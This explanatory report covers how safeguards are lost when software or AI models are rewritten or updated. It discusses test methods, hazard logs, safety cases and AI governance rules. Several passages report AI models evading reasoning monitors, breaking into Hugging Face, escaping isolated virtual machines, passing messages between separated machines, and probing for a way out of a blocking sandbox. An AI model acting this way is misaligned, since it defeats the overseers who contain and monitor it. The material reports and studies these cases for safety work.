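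(Newer models have followed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates from November.)

The drop for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt means that harmful responses rose from about 31 to 53 per 1,000 harmful requests. With the prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, the two models scored almost the same, 99.54% and 99.53%. The prompt was therefore compensating for a weaker model, much as the Therac-20's fuses compensated for errors in its software. A business that builds a product on Fable 5.1 without such instructions gets the weaker behaviour, although Anthropic has other protections that these tests left out. If Anthropic shortened its website's prompt, the difference could appear there too.

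OpenAI's results are the best of the three companies'. Astra did at least as well as Sol in all of the main safety tests. On requests with images, OpenAI reports one decline, for hateful content, which was small enough to be chance. But OpenAI built the main tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The tests leave out most of what those models got right, so a new model has much more room to improve on them than to get worse. OpenAI also retests new models against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) from earlier rounds of testing, which is a better way to check whether earlier fixes still work.

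Astra also weakened a safeguard outside the model, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning, because it is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to hide, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. Still, a monitor that worked well on Sol may miss things on Astra even if no one changes the monitor, as happened with the Boston hospital's thyroid alert.

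### Better on average, worse in places

A model can improve its overall score while losing safeguards it used to have. Suppose a team sends the same 1,000 harmful prompts to an old model and a new one:

| | New model safe | New model unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model safe | 885 | 15 | 900 |
| Old model unsafe | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The new model handles 40 prompts safely that the old one didn't, and fails on 15 that the old one handled safely. This net gain of 25 raises the score from 90% to 92.5%. The update is an improvement on average, but a report that gives only the score will not show the 15 safety regressions, which may be concentrated in one area. If all 15 are about stalking, and the old model handled all 20 of the test's stalking prompts safely, the new one handles only five.

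Reporting safety results separately for each subject helps reveal regressions. Between biological weapons and surveillance, Claude Opus 5.5 improved on one and got worse on the other, which an average could hide. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that the model "outperforms" its predecessor on safety overall, yet the row for text shows violations rising by 0.10 percentage points, or one prompt in 1,000. That increase hardly matters, but the same overall claim could hide a larger one.

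To find the 15 failures, the team has to keep the old model's answers and compare them with the new model's, prompt by prompt. Some of the 15 are probably due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If both models handle a prompt safely nine times out of ten, it will look newly unsafe in 9% of single comparisons (0.9 × 0.1). Running each of the 15 prompts many times on both models will show which losses are real.

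### When fewer refusals are an improvement

A model that refuses less often may only have stopped refusing requests it should have answered all along. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous needs an answer, and so does a programmer who asks how to kill a process on a computer. Google explains Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, saying that newer models are more willing to answer prompts that earlier ones may have wrongly refused. This is a good reason to accept fewer refusals, but Google also has an interest in giving it because its safety scores have fallen.

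Developers can tell the difference by testing harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects and reporting the two results separately. If the model refuses fewer harmless requests but just as many harmful ones, the update has corrected a fault. If it refuses fewer of both, it has become more compliant in general and has probably lost some of its safeguards. Google's card for 2.5 Flash doesn't give a rate of unjustified refusals, so Google's explanation could be right, but readers can't confirm it from the card.

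Anthropic published both rates for Fable 5.1, and they don't support that explanation. Fable 5 had wrongly refused only 0.01% of harmless requests, so there was almost no over-refusal to correct, yet Fable 5.1 gave more harmful responses. But the harmless requests may have been too easy to reveal much over-refusal.

The result also depends on what the test counts as harmful. Most of Fable 5.1's decline relative to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of those it marked as failures discouraged drug use. Some doctors would consider advice on safer injection good care, so a person has to read the answers before calling the whole decline a loss of safety.

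The person who reads the test results may be under pressure to approve a release and can easily decide afterwards that a missing refusal was never needed. Before training the update, a team can guard against this by writing down which test requests the model should refuse.

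## Which tests show that a safeguard survived a rewrite?

A passing test is evidence that a safeguard survived only if the test would have failed without that safeguard. The download service's tests all passed after the rewrite dropped the path check, because each requested a file that any visitor may download. The table lists six methods that can give better evidence, in roughly the order a team would adopt them.

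| Method | When to use it | Would it have caught the missing path check? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | with every fix | yes, if the new team ran it |
| Characterisation tests | before the rewrite | only if they included a hostile request |
| Differential testing | during the rewrite | only if it included hostile requests |
| Deliberate removal | once the tests exist | yes, by showing that no test covered the check |
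| Live check | after release | yes, within minutes |
| Design that can't run unsafely | when planning the system | yes, if the protection was outside the rewritten code |

### Regression tests for the cause

A regression test should fail on the version before the fix and pass on the version after it. For the download service, the simplest such test requests `../../etc/passwd` and fails unless the service rejects the request. This test would have caught the missing check as soon as the new team ran it. It sends an ordinary web request, so it works whatever language the service is written in. A test that calls a function inside the old program is less useful here because the team discards the test along with the program.

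A test that replays the reported attack may miss new ways to exploit the same flaw. Suppose the old system let a request name a file outside the public folder. A rewrite can open new ways of doing that. In Python and Rust, for example, the standard function for joining a folder to a file name drops the folder if the name begins with `/`. If the rewrite uses one of these languages, an attacker might only have to request `/etc/passwd`.

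A test aimed at the cause would put a marker file outside the public folder, request it in every way the developers can think of, and fail if the service ever returned its contents. The test should also request `report.pdf`, because otherwise a service that refused every request would pass.

*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for using both kinds of request. Bui and colleagues collected 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects and paired a security test for each one with the project's ordinary tests. AI tools and agents wrote 119 patches that passed the security tests, but 15 of them failed the ordinary tests because they broke something else. Bui and colleagues read the other 104 and judged that 98 did the same job as the developers' own fixes.

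They also had to decide whether a test that arrived with a fix really checked the flaw, and they asked three questions that would suit any security test:

- Does it check that the program refuses the dangerous input or makes it harmless, and not merely that a new feature works?
- Does it run the code that the fix changed, so that it fails before the fix and passes afterwards for that reason?
- Does it match the attack in the published report?

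Safari's 2013 test would probably have met all three conditions, but it missed the flaw's return because the flaw came back by a route nobody had reported. The questions help developers check whether a test fits the report, but developers still have to work out what else the same cause makes possible.

AI tools often fix only the reported trigger. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested AI-written patches for 112 old bugs. Under good conditions, many patches blocked the input that had caused the original crash. Far fewer passed the tests the projects' developers had added with their own fixes, and newer models were only slightly better.

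Some of the other patches may be too strict rather than unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, PHP's `range()` function could crash when a program gave it a number and an empty list. The developers' repair stopped the crash and still let programs combine a number with a numeric string, which PHP allows. A cruder repair that rejects every such mixture is too strict, but it isn't unsafe. It passes the crash test and PHP's older tests, and fails only the developers' new test.

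Many fixes have no test. *A Match Made in Heaven?* (2025), a study of security tests, gives the example of CVE-2010-0684, a flaw in the messaging program ActiveMQ, which the developers fixed in three commits without adding a test. The two benchmarks leave such fixes out, so their results come from projects with better testing habits. A team planning a rewrite can still go through its old CVE entries and write the missing tests.

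### Recording what the old code does

Some safeguards have no CVE entry or incident report, as with the cache rule that vinext lacked. Michael Feathers, in the book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, recommends what he calls characterisation tests, which record what existing code does, whether or not it is right. The recipe is short:

1. Run a piece of the old code inside a test.
2. Tell the test to expect a result that is certainly wrong.
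3. Read the failure message to see what the code really did.
4. Change the test to expect that.
5. Repeat with other inputs.

For a web service, a team can send requests to the old version and save the responses as tests. These tests need to include a request that the path check refuses, because a rewritten service without that check will still pass a thousand tests recorded from ordinary downloads.

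Requests that the old service refused make good first tests, and its logs may already contain some. Attackers often try path traversal on public websites, so a few months of logs would probably include an example. The team can also use a coverage tool, which shows which lines of code ran during a test. If the test consisted of a thousand ordinary downloads, the tool would show that the line that refuses a request never ran. The team would then know that it hadn't recorded what that line does, even if nobody remembered why it was there.

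A tutorial from the programming education site freeCodeCamp advises first finding out what the code changes, which other systems it touches and who uses its output. It also says the goal isn't to keep every old behaviour forever. Some of the behaviours the team records will be faults, and a person has to decide which. It seems safest to keep any refusal nobody can explain until someone has investigated it.

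Saved answers also leave out anything the team didn't think to record, such as timing. For example, an AI agent wrote an insecure password check for Django that gave the right answers but too quickly. Nobody seems to have measured how many safeguards characterisation tests preserve, so the case for them rests mostly on programmers' experience.

### Comparing the old and new systems

Differential testing sends the same input to two programs and reports any difference. Nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand, so a computer can make up the inputs and try millions of them. For the download service, it would go like this:

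1. Give both versions identical files, including a marker file outside the public folder.
2. Take real requests from the logs, then make hostile ones by adding `../`, coded characters and extra slashes.
3. Send every request to both versions.
4. List every request that one version refuses and the other answers.

The missing check would appear in the list almost at once.

Amazon's developers used this method on Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes, they wrote a readable model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the model had important security properties. They then compared the model with the real program, written in Rust, on random inputs designed to reach most of the code. Both the proofs and the comparison exposed subtle bugs before release.

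A team can also run both systems at once, sending the new one a copy of live traffic while the old one keeps answering users. This tests the new system on real data, but the traffic may contain few attacks, so the team should add simulated ones. The team also has to keep the new system from acting on what it receives. A trading firm, for instance, can't let both the old and new routers send every customer's order to the exchange.

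Either kind of comparison produces many harmless differences, such as reworded error messages, and people who read hundreds of them may dismiss one that matters. Requests that only the old system refused deserve attention first.

### Why a comparison can't reveal a masked hazard

A test that compares the old and new programs' outputs will pass if both programs contain the same fault, because they give the same wrong answer. Ariane 5's inertial reference system ran practically the same software as Ariane 4's. Both versions would have worked on Ariane 4's flight data and shut down on Ariane 5's. Comparing their outputs would not have revealed the problem, because the change was in the flight path, which wasn't part of either program.

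The download service could fail like this too. Suppose the old code never had a path check, but it ran in an environment where the operating system let it open only the public folder. The team tests both versions in that environment, and both fail to open `/etc/passwd`. The team then installs the new version on a server without the restriction, where it sends the account list to anyone who requests it.

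Comparing the versions, each in the environment where it will run, would expose this problem because the comparison would then include the containment. Comparing complete machines might also have exposed the Therac-25's typing fault, if someone had typed fast enough, because the Therac-20 had circuits that blocked the beam.

A team that doesn't know which safeguard contained the old fault can easily leave it out when comparing the old and new versions, or supply it to both. The team therefore also needs tests for what must never happen, such as the service sending a file from outside the public folder, regardless of what the old version did. Cedar's developers had a better standard than an old program because they tested against a model they had proved to have the properties they wanted.

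### Deleting the safeguard on purpose

Even with all these tests, a team can't be sure that any of them would fail if a safeguard were missing. The team can check directly by deleting the safeguard from a copy of the program and running the tests. Mutation testing tools automate this by making many small changes, called mutants, and reporting the ones that don't make any test fail.

The team has to do this to the old code, because the rewritten service has no check to delete. In outline, the old code looks like this:

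```
if the file is outside /srv/public/:
    refuse
send the file
```

If the team had deleted the first two lines and run the old download tests, the tests would still have passed. The team would then have learned, before writing any new code, that it needed another test.

Google has published the most evidence on mutation testing. During code review, its tool alters lines that a developer has just edited and shows the developer up to seven of these changes, called mutants, per file that no test caught. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed 14.7 million mutants from about six years of use. Developers who saw mutants wrote more tests than those who saw only coverage reports. As a file went through more rounds of mutation testing, new mutants in it became less likely to go uncaught, which suggests that the tests were getting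 better.

Petrović and colleagues then looked at 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google had fixed. For 1,043 of them, or about 70%, mutation testing would have shown the developer an uncaught mutant in the code where the bug was, and the test that came with the eventual fix catches that mutant. This doesn't mean that it would have prevented 70% of the bugs, since the developer might have ignored the mutant or written a test that missed the bug. The bugs were also of all kinds, and the study doesn't say how many involved safeguards. Still, most of the revealing mutants came from deleting blocks of code, which is the change most like losing a safeguard. (It was also the change that produced the most mutants.)

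An automatic tool could still overlook the path check. Google's tool makes only one change per line. If it reversed the condition in the first line, the service would refuse `report.pdf`, an ordinary test would fail, and the tool would count the line as tested. Petrović and colleagues found that different changes to one line usually have the same result, so one is normally enough. A check that never refuses anything during testing is an exception.

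The tool also skipped lines that no test ran. Here those would include the refusal itself, though Google's coverage report would have shown that no test ran it. At the time of the study, the tool couldn't delete statements such as `return`, which programmers often use to refuse a request. It also ignored logging statements, and OpenSSH's lost safeguard was a condition around one.

A team can avoid some of these gaps by deliberately adding the faults it wants its tests to catch. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI adds privacy faults to a copy of the code and then writes tests to catch them. The system made 9,095 faulty versions of the code, called mutants, and 571 tests. According to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), each new test catches a fault that no existing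 test could, whereas a test written to raise coverage may catch nothing. When Meta's engineers tried the system on Messenger and WhatsApp, they accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

The usual objection to mutation testing is that it takes too much work. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports almost 17 million mutants at Google, of which developers saw 2 million. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a Facebook study, argues from earlier figures that around 90% of Google's mutants may have been wasted effort. That seems harsh, because a mutant that a test catches is evidence that the test works. In any case, a team preparing a rewrite can delete just the safeguards it knows about, one at a time, and run the tests each time. This might take an afternoon.

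Deleting code to see whether a test fails can't reveal that a safeguard was never written. Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of the bugs that no mutant (a small, deliberate change to the code) would have exposed. For 23 of them, they could think of no obvious change to the code that would have helped expose the bug. Some of these bugs were in settings and others in the program's specification.

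### Testing the live system

All of these tests can pass and then be out of date as soon as someone changes a setting or moves the service to another server. A live check sends the running system something it should refuse and raises an alarm if the system accepts it.

Every five minutes, a small program could request a harmless marker file outside the download service's public folder and raise an alert if the service returned it. It would have raised one within five minutes of the rewrite's release. An attacker could still have got in first, so a live check can't replace tests before release, but five minutes is much shorter than the three years for which OpenSSH's released versions were exposed.

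The program should also request `report.pdf` each time, because a network failure would keep it from getting the marker file and could look like a refusal. Staff should occasionally point the program at an unprotected copy of the service to check that the alarm still works.

A hospital can test its alerts with an invented patient, but the test can miss a failure if the patient's record is old. In Boston, an invented patient entered before the drug's code changed would have kept the old code, so the thyroid alert would have kept appearing. To catch the failure, staff would have needed to enter a new invented patient regularly, with a prescription dated more than a year back.

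Testing other safeguards is too dangerous while people are using the system. A clinic could test a radiotherapy machine's interlocks each morning before the first patient arrives.

OpenAI has described a much larger version of this kind of testing. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported in August that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was investing in automated tests in which models continuously probe its research systems with simulated attacks. In September another model reached the internet through a misconfigured server. OpenAI stopped its main training work and resumed it on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

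OpenAI described its new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. Its most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web and no live connection. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI told its strongest models to try to escape, and that they used hundreds of billions of tokens trying. Some escaped from their isolated virtual machines, and others passed messages between machines meant to be separate. OpenAI responded with new detection systems and contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. By November, its strongest models were testing the containment continually, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

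These models can look for unknown routes, whereas the download service's live check only repeats a known attack. The two work well together because each new route a model finds can become a lightweight test that runs every few minutes.

OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, but it can't count attempts it never noticed. The day before OpenAI published its account, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. OpenAI accepts that stronger models may find weaknesses that are still unknown.

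### Designs in which the unsafe version won't run

The last method is to arrange the program so that leaving out the safeguard stops it from compiling or starting. In many languages, a programmer can define a special type of value that only one function is able to create:

```
check(request)     gives back a PublicFile, or refuses
send(PublicFile)   accepts nothing else
```

If a developer forgets to call `check`, they have no `PublicFile` to give to `send`, and the compiler rejects the program. This catches the mistake even if nobody thinks of an attack or remembers to run a test.

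This would protect the download service from careless editing, but it wouldn't have helped with the rewrite. The new team started from a list of features, so it would have written a new `send` function that accepted any path. To survive a rewrite, the protection has to be outside the code the team replaces. For example, the company's servers could run a short test whenever a service starts. The test would try to read a marker file outside the folders the service needs, and the server would shut the service down if the read succeeded. The rewritten download service would then have needed some kind of protection to go live.

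The 2013 fix in Safari changed a type, and the compiler accepted the 2016 edit that reversed it. Stone mentions that the code-search tool CodeQL could have looked for a route from the vulnerable function to the code that triggers page scripts. If WebKit's developers had searched every build for functions that can trigger scripts while holding a raw pointer, they might have caught the 2016 edit. The search would also have guarded against the cause of the flaw, which the 2013 test didn't.

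The strongest evidence for this approach is the fall in memory errors on Android after Google began writing new code in Rust, whose compiler enforces memory-safety rules. There is less evidence for other kinds of safeguard, though Chen and colleagues had promising results from rejecting AI revisions that removed defensive code. Stopping also has drawbacks, since nobody can use a service that won't start, and staff under pressure may turn the protection off. Even so, stopping is safer than carrying on without a login check, as vinext did.

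### Safeguards inside a model

Deliberate removal and compiler checks are hard to apply to a refusal that a model has learned, because there is no line of code to delete and no type to check. Regression testing is easier to apply. When a model does something harmful, its developers can save the conversation, write down which answers would be acceptable, and rerun the conversation on every later release. OpenAI does something like this when it retests new models against old jailbreaks.

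One safe answer isn't enough. If a model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance that it gives only safe answers in 300 tries is:

```
0.99^300 = about 0.05, or 5%
```

Developers need about 300 safe answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe answers is below 1%. Repeating this for each of a large set of old failures takes a lot of computing, so it makes sense to use most of it on the most dangerous ones.

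A fixed set also becomes less useful with time. If developers train a model on the saved conversations, it may learn to handle those and little else, so they should keep some out of training. The set includes only behavior seen in earlier models. OpenAI reports that its previous models would stop and return to the user when a sandbox blocked them, while a newer one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out. A set built from the older models' failures would have contained few examples of this behavior. Developers therefore have to keep searching for new failures and add them to the set before the next release.

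## Which organisational rules keep safeguards from being dropped?

A test can reveal that a safeguard is missing, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. An organisation therefore also needs a person who knows why the safeguard exists and has the authority to stop its removal. A failing test would not have stopped the Linux developer who withdrew the Dirty COW fix on purpose. In June 2026, staff at OpenAI let an evaluation continue after getting an alert about the company's agents.

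OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a fault in the network settings. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The work didn't stop for another two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after the automated detection.

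### Flixborough

Chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades through management of change, a procedure for reviewing changes to the plant before workers make them. Its best-known origin is the explosion at the Nypro works in Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974. The explosion killed 28 workers and injured 36, according to Jenson, Lawford and colleagues in *Safety under scrutiny*.

One of the plant's reactors had cracked. To keep production going, staff took it out and joined the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, records that nobody made a drawing of the pipe before building it or pressure-tested it after installing it. Staff did a few calculations of its strength, but none covered its bent shape or the flexible joints. The plant had no works engineer because the last one had left and the company hadn't found a replacement.

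The pipe carried the liquid where it was supposed to go for two months. In software terms, it passed a functional test every day. Then it gave way and released 10 to 15 tonnes of boiling cyclohexane, a flammable liquid.

Engineers still disagree about why the pipe failed when it did. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes a theory that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and caused a sudden rise in pressure. Experiments for HSE in 2000 produced a rise of almost 4 bar this way. But even if water set off the failure, someone should have worked out beforehand how much pressure the pipe could stand.

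An earlier change had probably caused the crack. In the companion article *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Mundy explains that staff had sprayed cooling water on the outside of the reactor to deal with a small leak. The water contained an additive that can crack steel. Mundy thinks a review might have missed this, and the same limit applies to all such reviews, because reviewers can only raise dangers they know about.

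Mundy also says plants tend to treat management of change as a job for engineers and neglect changes that engineers don't lead. The Boston hospital's thyroid alert failed for a similar reason. Someone changed a drug's code number, and nobody thought of that as a change to the alert.

### What the US rule requires

In the United States, plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals have to follow 29 CFR 1910.119, which eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* sets out. Paragraph (l) requires a written procedure for changes. Before making one, the company has to consider:

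- the technical reason for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes it requires to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

The company must then train the affected workers before start-up and update its written records. If the change is big enough to alter the plant's safety information, the company must also carry out a safety review before start-up. A parallel US rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller, requires nearly the same checks: the equipment matches its design, the procedures are in place and adequate, the change went through management of change, and the workers have been trained.

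The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a new part that meets the original design specification. A team that calls its work a refactoring or a like-for-like rewrite is claiming much the same exemption. But a rewrite can meet the specification and still drop a safeguard that the specification leaves out. The team that rewrote the download service met its specification in full but dropped the path check, which the specification didn't include.

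Having a procedure doesn't ensure that people use it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) describes a plant where workers in a hurry connected a pressure sensor with light tubing. Nobody reviewed the tubing because the workers regarded it as temporary. About three years later it burst, liquid at 360°C caught fire, and the fire destroyed the plant. AIChE points out that the Flixborough accident also involved a temporary pipe, which was badly supported and had not been reviewed.

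Cases like this show how management of change fails but not how often, because investigators look into unreviewed changes that end in a fire and hardly anyone counts the rest.

### The hazard log

A reviewer can protect a safeguard only if they can find out that it exists. Developers of safety-critical software therefore keep a hazard log, a list of the dangers they have identified and what controls each one. An entry for the download service might look like this:

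| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A visitor obtains a file from outside the public folder |
| Safeguard | The service resolves each path, then refuses any location outside `/srv/public/` |
| Reason | An attacker downloaded the account list |
| Owner | Lead developer, web services |
| Proof that it works | A test requests a marker file in several hostile ways; a live check repeats this every five minutes |
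| Recheck if | anyone changes how the service reads paths, its language, its server, or the ways to reach the files |

The owner is a job and not a named person, so that the entry still has an owner after somebody leaves.

The last row makes a change impact analysis possible. This is a study, before a change, of what the change could affect. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires one before any modification. For the rewrite of the download service, it would go roughly like this:

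1. List what the rewrite will change: the language, the code that reads paths, and perhaps the server.
2. Search the log for every entry that mentions any of these.
3. For each entry, decide whether to carry the safeguard over, replace it with something else, or retire it.
4. Have the owner approve that decision.
5. Run the entry's proof on the new version before release.

A team that switched to numbered documents would choose "replace" in the third step, and the log would record why the old check was removed. The team building a mobile app would also find the entry, because an app is another way to reach the files. An entry for the Boston hospital's thyroid alert could have included an instruction to recheck the alert whenever a drug code changed.

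Projects such as Firefox have good reason to keep some of these entries secret for a while. The log can still help if the people who approve changes can read it, because a reviewer can tell a programmer to leave a line alone without explaining the attack it prevents.

A hazard log contains only what somebody has noticed, and it goes out of date unless updating it is part of finishing a change.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

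A safety case combines this information into an evidence-based argument that a whole system is safe enough to use. For the download service, the main claim might be that no visitor can obtain a private file. One supporting argument would be that every request passes through the path check, with evidence including the results of hostile tests and a list of every way to reach the files. The main advantage of a safety case over a list of tests is that it covers the whole system. Adding a mobile app with its own code would make the argument false, even though the website's tests would all still pass.

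But people can also write a safety case without thinking very hard about safety. On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had added the in-flight refuelling capability years after the aircraft entered service. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined a safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up shortly before the fire.

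The Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case missed the main dangers because the people writing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flights was safe anyway. Consultants' fees came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

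The safety case was supposed to test whether the Nimrod was safe, but the people who wrote it assumed that it was. AECL made the same mistake with the Therac-25's software, which had seemed reliable on earlier machines.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. The Review recommended calling such documents "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that it also proposed making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Having people who know the system write the document would probably matter more than the new name.

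The Haddon-Cave Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the dangers and prevented the loss of XV230, so Haddon-Cave was not arguing against safety cases in general. One sign that a safety case is useful is that writing it leads someone to change the system.

### What AI companies have adopted

日本時事新聞 reports that in November 2026 OpenAI described three stages for managing a model: research inside an isolated environment, use by its own staff, and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, for instance, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. OpenAI also installs the same filters against hacking and biological weapons as in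 the public version.

That last rule partly closes one of the gaps behind the attack on Hugging Face in July, when internal tests lacked the safeguards on released products. The gap remains in part because the rule applies to staff use, while in the research stage OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI also wants something like a safety case before each major training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Aviation safety cases don't always meet that standard either, as the Nimrod's shows.

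According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI says that several senior managers should review the safety case, each with the power to veto the training. It also says that the managers in charge of the training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and that the training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, let the company's leaders reject an internal advisory group's recommendations about safeguards. Giving each reviewer a veto is a clear improvement. But the reviewers OpenAI mentions include the head of research and the chief scientist, who may want the training to go ahead. The safety lead's veto is probably the most useful, as long as using it doesn't damage that person's career.

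Anthropic publishes each new version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy with a marked-up copy of the changes, so readers can see which commitments it has deleted (Anthropic, 2026). It also has a policy for staff who report violations, which includes protection from retaliation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument claim by claim, much like a safety case, and covers a review that takes place before staff start using a model.

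*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 11 months in a system that contractors used, a gap that covered 133 million exchanges.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases too. The September 2025 version calls for a safety case review before public release once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. For models that could speed up AI research, it also calls for a review before large-scale use inside the company.

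METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have policies that set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These levels are a sensible way to decide when to strengthen safeguards, but they are less useful for noticing that an existing one has gone, because removing a filter doesn't make the model any more capable.

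### What the law requires after a change

The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess whether the system complies with the Act before selling it. The maker must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that either affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. If another company makes such a change, it takes on the maker's duties.

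The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026. The postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as the maker of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand maths problems uses far less than that, but it can still weaken the model's refusals.

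California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing power) or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially", but large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide what counts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes a model's capabilities, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems that increase the risk, and serious incidents.

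### Do these rules cover a rewrite?

A change to the model triggers most of the AI rules. The table shows how they would apply if a company rewrote the software around the model but left the model unchanged.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does a software rewrite count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged reviews | a model moves to staff use or public release | not by itself |
| OpenAI's report updates | more training, riskier uses or connections, serious incidents | only if OpenAI has reason to think the risk has risen |
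| Anthropic's internal review | staff are about to start using a model | not by itself |
| Google DeepMind's safety case review | a model with certain dangerous abilities is due for release | not by itself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | an unplanned change affects compliance or purpose | yes, if it does either |
| California's SB 53 | release of a new or substantially modified model | probably not |

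SB 53 gives some protection against dropped safeguards, because large developers can be liable for up to $1 million per violation if they break their own published frameworks. A developer that promised a filter in its framework and lost it in a rewrite could therefore be penalised.

OpenAI has to update its report if it believes that the risk has risen, but if a rewrite accidentally drops a filter and nobody notices, nobody has a reason to believe that. OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, but it won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, and losing a filter doesn't change them.

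The same framework includes part of a better rule. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold, much like the "recheck if" row of a hazard log. If those conditions included any change to the filters or to the code that calls them, a rewrite would trigger a review before anything had gone wrong.

Minor model releases can also get a full review. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a minor version, with its own risk assessment, a section on internal use and a change log. Nothing comparable seems to exist for the serving code, although a change to it was enough to bring back Grok's old instructions.

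In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Such a pause doesn't keep existing safeguards from being dropped, because engineers can still rewrite the software around the models that people already use.

A company can reduce its dependence on review by putting a safeguard where most rewrites won't touch it. OpenAI built a central system called Control Room that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 explains that the stop happens in the software that runs the model, so it works whether or not a researcher's own program has a stop function. If Control Room fails, output from OpenAI's most advanced research models stops too. Researchers can rewrite their experiments without losing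 this safeguard, but changes to Control Room need much stricter review.

### Urgent fixes

A reasonable objection to these rules is that they are slow. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, spending a week collecting signatures may do more harm than a careless patch. Safeguards also cost money. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Developers who have to fill in forms for every small edit will probably stop reading the forms.

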